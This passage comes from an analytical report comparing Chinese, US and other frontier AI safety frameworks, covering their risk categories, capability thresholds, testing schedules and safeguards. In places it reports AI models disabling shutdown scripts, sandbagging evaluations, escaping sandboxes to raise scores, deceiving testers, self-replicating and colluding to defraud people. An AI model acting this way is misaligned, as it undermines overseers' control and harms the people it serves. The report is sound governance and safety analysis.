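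There is no sign of a version 2.0 of the institute framework, so the list above is the one to use. Liu and colleagues' report is version 1.5 of the technical companion. The "v2.0" that Concordia AI launched in July 2026 is its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which publishes risk indices for models.

### The TC260 framework

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies took part in the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the committee kept its earlier method of classifying risks and then matching technical and governance measures to them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three classes:

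- Inherent risks come from the technology: models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. They include hallucination, biased training data, stolen model weights and interrupted chip supplies.
- Application risks come from use. Agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), robots and other embodied AI, and cyberattacks each have their own heading.
- Secondary risks are wider effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

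In the official English table of contents, the third class is "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures, but the Chinese word is *yansheng* (衍生) in both.

Version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as effects on employment, to the two original risk classes, and version 3.0 turned to agents and embodied AI, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

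Loss of control appears in all three of TC260's risk classes, so it is easy to undercount. Under inherent risks, TC260 describes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Under application risks, it describes an agent with a legitimate task that decides to attack another system and does so unaided. The third class includes AI escaping human control. Preventing loss of control is also one of TC260's five governing principles, so that AI "always" remains under human control.

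A box in the section on inherent risks gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others deliberately performed worse once they recognised that they were being tested. Still others broke out of an isolated environment and into real external systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no developer, but the last example strongly resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident two months earlier.

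TC260 included weapons in version 2.0 as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons", in China Daily's wording. The concern is that broad training data may contain basic knowledge about these weapons. None of the US lists includes missiles. These documents use "loss of control" broadly. Here it means that people lose control of knowledge, which can happen without the AI doing anything unexpected.

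The matrix cites version 2.0 for the weapons item because the evidence that version 3.0 keeps it is good but indirect. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, describes version 3.0 as including all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans. Four days before the release, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks involving AI as well as loss of control. A committee working under that regulator's guidance would be unlikely to drop the subject the same week.

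TC260's framework only partly covers automated AI research. The committee warns in the preface to version 3.0 that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. This warning is general and has none of the detail that the committee gives to topics such as agent memory.

The largest difference from the company frameworks is in the last column. OhmyNews lists items in version 3.0 that it could not find in American documents: illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, cognitive warfare, "information cocoons" (in which personalised content closes users off from other views), damage to cultural diversity, unequal access to AI, and the strain on carbon targets. Some of these are familiar worries about social media and energy use. The ideological security item concerns the state's control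 of political speech, which a Western safety researcher would probably not count as a safety risk.

### How both kinds of list can be called "AI safety"

OhmyNews attributes the difference to what AI risk means in each country. It argues that the United States understands it as technology escaping human control, and China as technology escaping the order of state and society. This explanation has some merit. Because *anquan* also covers control of content, a Chinese official would not find it odd to see self-replication and illegal information in the same list of *anquan* risks.

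But the commentary compares guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, with proposals before the US Congress, such as developer audits and a ban on superintelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a closer American counterpart to TC260. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists environmental impacts, harmful bias and hateful content alongside information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group with international contributors, also discusses TC260's framework together with NIST's and the EU AI Act, and covers company frameworks separately. The breadth of a framework's risk list seems to depend at least as much on the type of organization that wrote it as on the country.

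A standards committee has reason to include any risk a regulator might later need to deal with. TC260 addresses developers, service providers and users, so its list of risks has to make sense for a hospital that buys a diagnostic system as well as for a laboratory that trains models. A company uses its framework for a narrower purpose, to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to train or release under current safeguards.

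OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Job losses might be severe, but they fail the last test because they build up over years and governments can respond. False news articles produced in large numbers would be hard to measure before release and hard to attribute to one model. Excluding these harms doesn't imply that OpenAI thinks they are unimportant.

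The frameworks differ more in which risks they prioritize than in which risks they list. The World Internet Conference sorts frontier risks into five areas and considers three the most pressing: misuse and crime, threats to the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems such as healthcare and energy. It regards effects on employment and education as slower to accumulate. It says catastrophic and existential risks could be far-reaching but are too poorly understood for firm conclusions, and it recommends assessing them in advance. The US company frameworks focus almost entirely on catastrophic risks.

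Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to that report, whose risk list includes deception, self-replication and loss of control. DeepSeek and Z.ai do not appear among the contributors. The report does not change Alibaba's row in the matrix, because the writing group states that it represents no institution's position.

A company that uses only a narrow list can pass all its own checks and still release a model that does a lot of ordinary damage. One that uses a broad list can work visibly on labelling, data quality and illegal content without ever testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The second problem is worse for a comparison of frontier safety, because TC260, with "present" in seven columns (three of them based on earlier versions), looks more thorough than Google DeepMind, with six. TC260 has no models to test, whereas DeepMind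 has promised to test its own for the risks it lists.

### Risks that the Chinese documents treat more fully

Collusion is the clearest case, since no US framework in the matrix has a separate entry for it. In the institute's test, several AI agents cooperate to trick people out of money or sensitive information, using impersonation and other deceptive tactics. This danger differs from that of a single capable model because the group could do harm even if each agent passed its own safety tests.

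For the same reason, the institute found collusion hard to fit into its framework. Each of the other six areas has a zone (green, yellow or red) that determines how a developer should proceed, but collusion has none. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* explains that collusion is a systemic risk, so developers cannot assess it from the relationship between model capability and risk alone. The institute is ahead of the US companies in studying the problem, but a developer that adopted its framework would still not know what result should make it stop.

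TC260 treats the risks from groups of machines as an engineering problem. It warns that in warehouses, traffic systems and production lines, one faulty or hostile unit could set off failures across the rest, and that a group may behave in ways nobody designed. Neither risk requires the machines to deceive anyone, so the warning complements the institute's work on collusion.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework gives much more space to agents and robots than the US frameworks do. TC260 separates four kinds of agent risk (identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, use of tools, and memory) and adds an appendix on managing them. For robots, it covers physical injury as well as emotional dependence and manipulation in care and companionship. US companies also worry about agents, but their frameworks mostly cover what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer.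 TC260 also considers what happens when an agent with too many permissions misunderstands a request.

Version 3.0 also describes safety problems with both open and closed models. People can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders have difficulty checking them. A US company framework is unlikely to list the problems with closed models, because the company would be naming itself as the source of the risk.

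The item on supply chains is harder to accept as a safety risk. TC260 cites "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off chips, software and services, a plain reference to US policy. The item has some practical basis, since a sudden loss of supply could disrupt a hospital or power company that relies on AI. But including it puts a trade grievance in the same class as models that deceive their testers, so an analyst comparing frontier risks should not count it.

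## How capability thresholds are defined

For each risk it has listed, a developer must decide how large a harm it wants to prevent, what a model would need to be able to do to cause that harm (the capability threshold), and what test result would show that a model can do it. Together, these decisions determine when the risk is serious enough to act on.

OpenAI's provisions on biological weapons specify a harm, a capability and a test. The harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The capability is helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The test is a set of tasks on the stages of making one, with a warning score that OpenAI chooses in advance.

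Frameworks often don't distinguish between a model's score on test tasks, its capability and the harm people cause with it, which makes the frameworks hard to compare. A model can score well on the tasks without having the capability, because real laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. It can also have the capability without anyone using it to cause the harm.

### The size of the harm

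| Document | Harm size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion |
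| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" or "significant", with no figures |
| Industry commitments | None |

An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the figures in both compliance documents and in xAI's framework, but not the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. It also says the Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently from the compliance document because the framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks.

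OpenAI's higher casualty figure makes less difference than it seems to, because OpenAI uses it to choose which risks to track. The company doesn't ask testers to estimate how many people each model might kill, and its High threshold for biological weapons contains no casualty figure.

Harm size matters much more in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the DeepMind framework. It has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which differ mainly in whether the expected harm is "severe" or only "significant". Google doesn't define either word, even in its glossary, so two assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still put it at different levels.

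Outside the United States, the industry commitments give no figure for the size of harm. Naver's 2024 text describes the harm from loss of control in words. G42's web summary gives no figure, though the downloadable framework might. Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report on its tests describes the risks as threats to public health, national security and social stability that could escalate quickly.

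### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI begins with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, and uses it to define two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The 2025 version of the framework dropped the earlier "low" and "medium" levels because OpenAI had not been using them to make decisions.

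| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction |
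| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The cyber definition in the table joins two conditions with "or", so a model has to meet only one of them. Astra, as OpenAI described it, met the first, so it did not also have to invent new kinds of attack.

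In the biological row, OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Without this fixed baseline, each new model could appear safe because it was only slightly more helpful than the one before.

OpenAI uses automated tests called scalable evaluations to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance to signal that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. An internal group then reviews all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more study.

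OpenAI defines High capability in its framework but does not give the test scores that would lead it to suspect a model has reached that level. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted soon after the framework's publication that OpenAI did not discuss the details of its capability tests there. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for more about the tests.

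The first category covers chemical threats less well than biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests as the indicator for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might not trigger the warning.

### Google's critical levels and early alarms

Google also starts from the ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, and calls that set a critical capability level. It defines five such levels, one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and two for machine-learning research.

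The weapons level applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber level also depends on severe harm, from high-impact attacks. The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, applies when a model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations.

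A model reaches Google's lower research level when developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically. Google can therefore confirm this only after the acceleration has happened. A model reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. It isn't clear whether "any team" means every team or just one.

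Because a model could improve between tests, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but it or a successor might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was badly set, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google was correcting a mistake or changing the threshold because it was inconvenient.

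Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. Google has set two, one of which is a lower version of the weapons level. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of their surroundings.

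The second of these replaced a much looser provision in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which gave levels for misalignment "for illustration only" and had no rule for when the risk was acceptable. A model that reaches the new tracked level gets periodic assessments, including of risky uses inside Google.

### Meta's tiers and G42's thresholds

Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. It started from catastrophic outcomes and identified scenarios that could produce them. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios, and high if it gave significant help but not enough to make the scenario possible. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model might not count as critical if other tools could do the same job. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026, so an analyst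 would need to check the new one before applying the old tiers to a current model.

G42 defines its frontier capability thresholds as critical points at which a system's capabilities require stronger safeguards because of elevated risk. This definition doesn't give the level of capability that triggers them. For cyberattacks, the summary doesn't specify how well defended the targets must be or how much human help is allowed, while OpenAI specifies both.

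G42's four-level scales rank protections rather than capabilities. "Level 3" describes how tightly G42 guards a model, not directly how dangerous the model is. Only the full framework can show how G42 gets from a test result to one of these levels.

### The institute framework's lines and zones

The institute framework uses two lines to divide risk into three zones. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

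To place the lines, the drafters analyse three things:

- The deployment environment is where the model operates and what it can reach. A chatbot on a public website has a different environment from an agent with access to laboratory equipment.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a terrorist, a careless user or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

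The same capability can pose a different threat depending on how a model is deployed. For example, if a model that can find mistakes in laboratory instructions is available only in a closed research service, to staff whose identity the operator has checked, the most likely threat source is an insider. If the developer releases the model's weights to the public, anyone could be the source and the developer can no longer monitor use, which makes the threat scenario much easier to complete.

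OpenAI and Google also consider who might misuse a model and how widely they plan to release it. But they mostly consider the release after deciding whether the model has reached a threshold, when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The institute considers the setting from the start. This is more realistic, but a model's zone may then change when its developer changes the product around it, so an analyst needs to record the setting along with the zone.

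### One biological model under four frameworks

The biological thresholds show how differently the four systems work.

| Document | Lower level | Higher level | What mainly decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create a known threat | Critical: helps experts develop a new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human intervention | The skill of the person and the novelty of the threat |
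| Google | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Critical: helps the same actors, with additional expected harm at severe scale | The scale of the harm |
| G42, web summary | "Potential misuse in biological weapon development" | None described | The possibility of misuse |
| Institute framework | Yellow line: a threat scenario that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome | Red line: the unacceptable outcome | Environment, threat source and capability together |

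A hypothetical model can guide a person with basic biology training through making a known biological agent. It detects and corrects mistakes, and it is far more useful than anything available in 2021. It cannot design a new agent or run a laboratory by itself. Experts think the most likely attack would kill a few dozen people.

OpenAI would probably rate the model High because it gives a novice substantial help with a known threat. The estimate of a few dozen deaths would not obviously change this, since the threshold sets no minimum number of deaths. The model would not be Critical, because it doesn't give experts anything new or work on its own.

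Google's classification of the model could depend on the estimate. If its assessors regard a few dozen deaths as significant but not severe, the model reaches only the tracked level. But if they think many people might attempt such attacks, the total expected harm could be severe, and the model would reach the critical level.

The model falls within G42's area of concern on any reading of the summary, but the summary isn't enough to determine which protections would follow. Under the institute framework, the model would probably be in the yellow zone if the developer planned a public release, because the threat scenario is concrete and the model supplies the missing skill. It would cross the red line if the developer thought the model could bring about the unacceptable outcome.

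The frameworks disagree more if the model is useful only to trained microbiologists, who could use it to make a known agent more quickly and cheaply. This case fits neither OpenAI's High threshold, which is about novices, nor the expert part of its Critical threshold, which is about new threats. OpenAI may have intended this, since it tracks only dangers that people could not already bring about with older tools. But the same model could reach Google's critical level if the expected harm were large enough, because a lone microbiologist with little money is still an actor with low resources.

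The result could also depend on whether the model normally refuses questions about weapons. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, so refusals would not lower its score. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of hazardous knowledge measure a model's tendency to refuse as well as what it knows. A model that normally refuses could therefore look safer in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests than in OpenAI's, even though its knowledge is the same.

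### How Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models

The institute framework is the only Chinese document in this comparison whose thresholds have been applied to a large group of models, with published results. For the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July that year, 13 with open weights and five closed.

The laboratory first measured general abilities such as coding, mathematics and tool use, so it could compare capability with risk. It then ran eleven kinds of risk test in the seven areas.

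| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; going from analysing a vulnerability to a working attack | All models below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in biological laboratory instructions; hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, including whether the model refuses | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
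| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to accept a goal while secretly pursuing another | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying the model's weights, code and software environment to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
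| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, account for the yellow results in both deception and self-replication. This fits the idea that planning ability makes these risks worse, but the laboratory's summary doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. Reasoning models are also often newer and more capable in other ways.

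The biological result is the hardest to interpret. Saying that crossing a threshold is "not ruled out" is a weaker claim than saying the threshold was "crossed", and the laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could claim more. Finding an error in written instructions is also only part of making a weapon. It is still reasonable to treat such a model with caution, as OpenAI did with Astra.

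The green result for cyber offence is now out of date for the strongest models. The laboratory noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. Fourteen months after the laboratory stopped accepting models for the 2025 edition, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. The two results are compatible because the laboratory tested older models and used a different threshold.

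The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes several tests harder and expands its set of simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments. In separate hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

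The laboratory also found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. It developed a training method that reduced how far models changed their opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36%, without lowering their general capabilities. In another experiment, a model could become dishonest across different subjects when only 1–5% of its training data was flawed.

The 2025 edition opens with a table that gives each test a zone. The corresponding table in 2026 describes the tests and marks the new ones but gives no zones, so it doesn't show whether the newer models have moved from green to yellow.

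### When developers test

A threshold is useful only if someone tests the model before it causes harm. OpenAI ties most of its testing to deployment. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It tests again when it significantly changes a model's conditions of use, for example by releasing the weights. If OpenAI expects a model to be dangerous during development, it tests an earlier version.

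OpenAI has no fixed schedule for this, but it can move quickly. It based its first finding about Astra on expert assessments and a few days of tests, and announced it the day after reaching it. A definitive finding took more than three weeks longer. If OpenAI had waited for the definitive finding before acting, it would have been developing a Critical model under weaker safeguards for most of August.

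Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It may give a small group of trusted testers access without this assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. After each later round of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of data, Google checks whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

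In April 2026, Google narrowed the condition for retesting its models. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google would reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. This saves effort on harmless improvements, but Google has to judge the risk before running the assessment meant to measure it.

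G42 promises to evaluate models throughout their life, but its summary doesn't specify how often. Shanghai AI Laboratory has run two rounds of tests, with cutoff dates for new models almost seven months apart. Its tests can show which released models have reached a threshold, but they can't stop a company from releasing such a model.

Naver may have the most specific rule. Secondary accounts say its 2024 framework calls for testing its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance improves sixfold. These numbers have not been confirmed against the Korean edition, and it is unclear whether Version 2.0 keeps the rule.

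The three-month part of Naver's rule would be easy for an outsider to understand, but the sixfold part would depend on what Naver measures. A model that already scores 20% on a test can't improve sixfold if the maximum score is 100%. The rule would work better with a measure that has no upper limit, such as the computing power used for training. Since METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's 2024 text, the rule would establish when to test a model but not which results should cause concern.

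### How hard testers try

Testers can miss a dangerous ability if they prompt a model poorly or give it too few tools. Elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, can affect a result as much as the wording of the threshold does.

When testing a model, OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve. It uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and let it work in several steps. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further for the test, because attackers could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

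A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, which is called sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must either use a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory treats sandbagging as a risk with its own test.

Google promises to test its models with "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power, but doesn't mention testing a version that doesn't refuse requests. It accepts that attackers may try harder than its own testers, except in AI research, where it thinks no outside group will put in much more effort than Google does. There it can use its own experience as evidence. If its researchers are making much faster progress with a model's help, the model may be near the threshold whatever its test scores are.

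Differences in elicitation matter most for models with public weights, because users can train away refusals. A test that counts refusals in a model's favor may be fair for a closed model whose developer controls every copy, but it probably underestimates the risk from models with public weights, including many that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025.

OpenAI has since proposed a more general kind of threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported in Ukrainian that OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on shared levels of intelligence and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. For the first level, they would have to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

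OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, possibly combined with other tests. It called this the closest thing to an "IQ" for models, but acknowledged that such scores don't guarantee that people can control a model. Perplexity also wouldn't show whether a model was better at biology or at hacking, so developers would still need separate thresholds for those risks. But they could use a shared measure to tell when to test again.

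## What safeguards a crossed threshold requires

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get a released model to do. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring for misuse and restricting access. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. A thief can run a stolen model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing.

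A promise of "appropriate safeguards" commits a developer to very little. Four questions test how specific a promise is:

1. **Is the measure named?** Encrypting the weights is a named measure. "Maximum security" is not.
2. **Is it tied to a threshold?** A reader should be able to tell which level of model ability makes the measure compulsory.
3. **Is there a standard of adequacy?** The text should state what the measure must achieve, such as defeating a certain kind of attacker or keeping harmful answers below a certain rate.
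4. **Can an outsider check it?** Someone outside the company should be able to test the model or read evidence that the measure is in place.

### Deployment safeguards in the US frameworks

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses safeguards separately for each release. It works out how the model could cause severe harm in that setting, picks safeguards against each route to harm, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what result counts as a pass. The framework therefore doesn't specify the passing results.

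According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI released GPT-5 under its High safeguards for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer only the safe part of them. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, monitored conversations as they happened. OpenAI could also act against individual accounts, and it used identifiers to trace misuse by users of other companies' products built on the model.

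Version 2 of the framework contains no such safeguards for models at the Critical level, which OpenAI considers the most dangerous. OpenAI wrote in it that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Until it had specified the safeguards, it was supposed to halt further development. Astra reached the Critical threshold while Version 2 was still in force, and OpenAI had to work out safeguards for it during the summer.

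Google lists safeguards it may use against misuse, including safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, payments to people who report flaws, and finding and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but it doesn't promise any particular one. For a model at a critical level, Google requires staff to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal body must accept the safety case before release. A model at the lower, tracked level needs a risk assessment but no safety case.

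Google requires the added likelihood of harm to be "acceptable" but doesn't define the term. It may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if several companies applied it, each could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

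For misuse risks, Google requires these safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. For AI research risks, it also requires them for some internal use. Version 3.0 of its framework covered large-scale internal use, while Version 3.1 covers "high-risk" internal use. The new wording includes small but dangerous projects, but Google could now exempt a very large project it judged low-risk.

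Anthropic's approach also depends on arguments. METR quotes Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under Version 2.2, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to meet a set of requirements called the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic had to show that it had:

- mapped the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically
- built several layers of defence
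- tested them with people acting as attackers
- prepared to find and fix breaches quickly
- decided in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk
- set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards
- applied all of this when another company hosted the model.

The testing requirement was the most demanding. Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The requirement specified a result, so Anthropic could change its tools without rewriting the policy. But outsiders would need to see the full argument to judge whether Anthropic had met the requirement.

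xAI gives numbers. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. That reasoning needs frequent review, given how quickly other companies' models have improved at hacking.

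Meta's earlier framework was simpler. Meta would not release a high-risk model and had to reduce the risk to "moderate", as the framework defined it.

### Security safeguards in the US frameworks

Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND ranks security by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures.

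| Google's critical capability level | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | 3 | 3 |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | 4 |

Google calls for less security for a model that helps people build weapons than for one that speeds up research. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A stolen research model could help its new owner build still more powerful models. The argument about weapons is weaker if a skilled thief publishes or sells the weights, because people who could not have stolen the model could then use it. Google accepts that a leak of a model that helps with weapons could be very damaging.

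Google created level 2+ in April 2026 to deal with insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include background checks, a team dedicated to insider threats, isolated environments for processing untrusted data, checks for tampering with training data, and a 24-hour response team. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute had criticised Google for not specifying its security measures. That criticism was slightly harsh, because a footnote in Version 3.0 listed examples. The new list is more detailed, but it still only covers what Google "may" do.

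Google also calls its security levels recommendations. It can decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. When it recommends level 4, it warns that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

METR reproduces the security provisions of the other US companies:

- **OpenAI** requires practices in six areas for High models: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development and supply chains, day-to-day security operations, and auditing.
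- **Anthropic**, in Version 2.2, named the attackers it aimed to stop. They included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. States using new methods against Anthropic in particular were outside the standard.
- **xAI** states that its security is good enough to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. It also tries to stop people collecting its models' reasoning on a large scale, because they could train a new model on it and reproduce many of the abilities without stealing any weights.
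- **Meta**, in its earlier framework, limited access to a critical model to a few experts. It promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost could justify weaker security.

### G42's eight levels

G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security safeguards. Its web summary names the measures at most levels. The full framework, which METR quotes, describes what each level must achieve.

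| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, with nothing new for catastrophic risks | Nothing new for catastrophic risks; the model may be suitable for open-source release |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour. A determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably or automate powerful cyberattacks. | Access controls, red-teaming (tests by people acting as attackers) and simulated attacks. Theft should be highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups. |
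| 3 | Red-teaming, phased release and adversarial testing. The model should resist sophisticated attempts at misuse. | Encryption, access controls involving several parties, and a "zero-trust" system that verifies every request. The weights and key algorithmic secrets should be safe from concerted attempts with state support. |
| 4 | No named measures. The model should resist concerted attempts at misuse with state support. | No named measures. The weights should be safe from concerted attempts at theft with state support. |

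G42's deployment levels are sensibly ordered by the expected attacker, who is a determined user at level 2, a sophisticated one at level 3 and one with a state's help at level 4. At level 2, G42 also aims to prevent fraud, misinformation and illegal images, which most US frameworks leave to other policies. However, red-teaming and adversarial testing show whether other safeguards work and don't themselves restrict anyone's use of a model.

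The security levels are less clear. State-sponsored thieves already appear at level 2, and the goals for levels 3 and 4 are almost identical. Level 3 covers algorithmic secrets, which the description of level 4 omits. An engineer could not tell from these descriptions what level 4 requires beyond level 3.

G42's deployment levels cover only products it releases outside the company, and they assume nobody has breached its security. If G42 can't reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict the model's release. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that G42 would have annual external reviews and publish a transparency report.

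### Naver's response matrix

Under Naver's 2024 framework, safeguards against misuse depend on both whether a system is for general or special use and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. The framework doesn't tie these safeguards to what a model can do.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General use** | Release the system and monitor it | Withhold it until Naver has added safety measures |
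| **Special use** | Give access only to authorised users | Do not release it |

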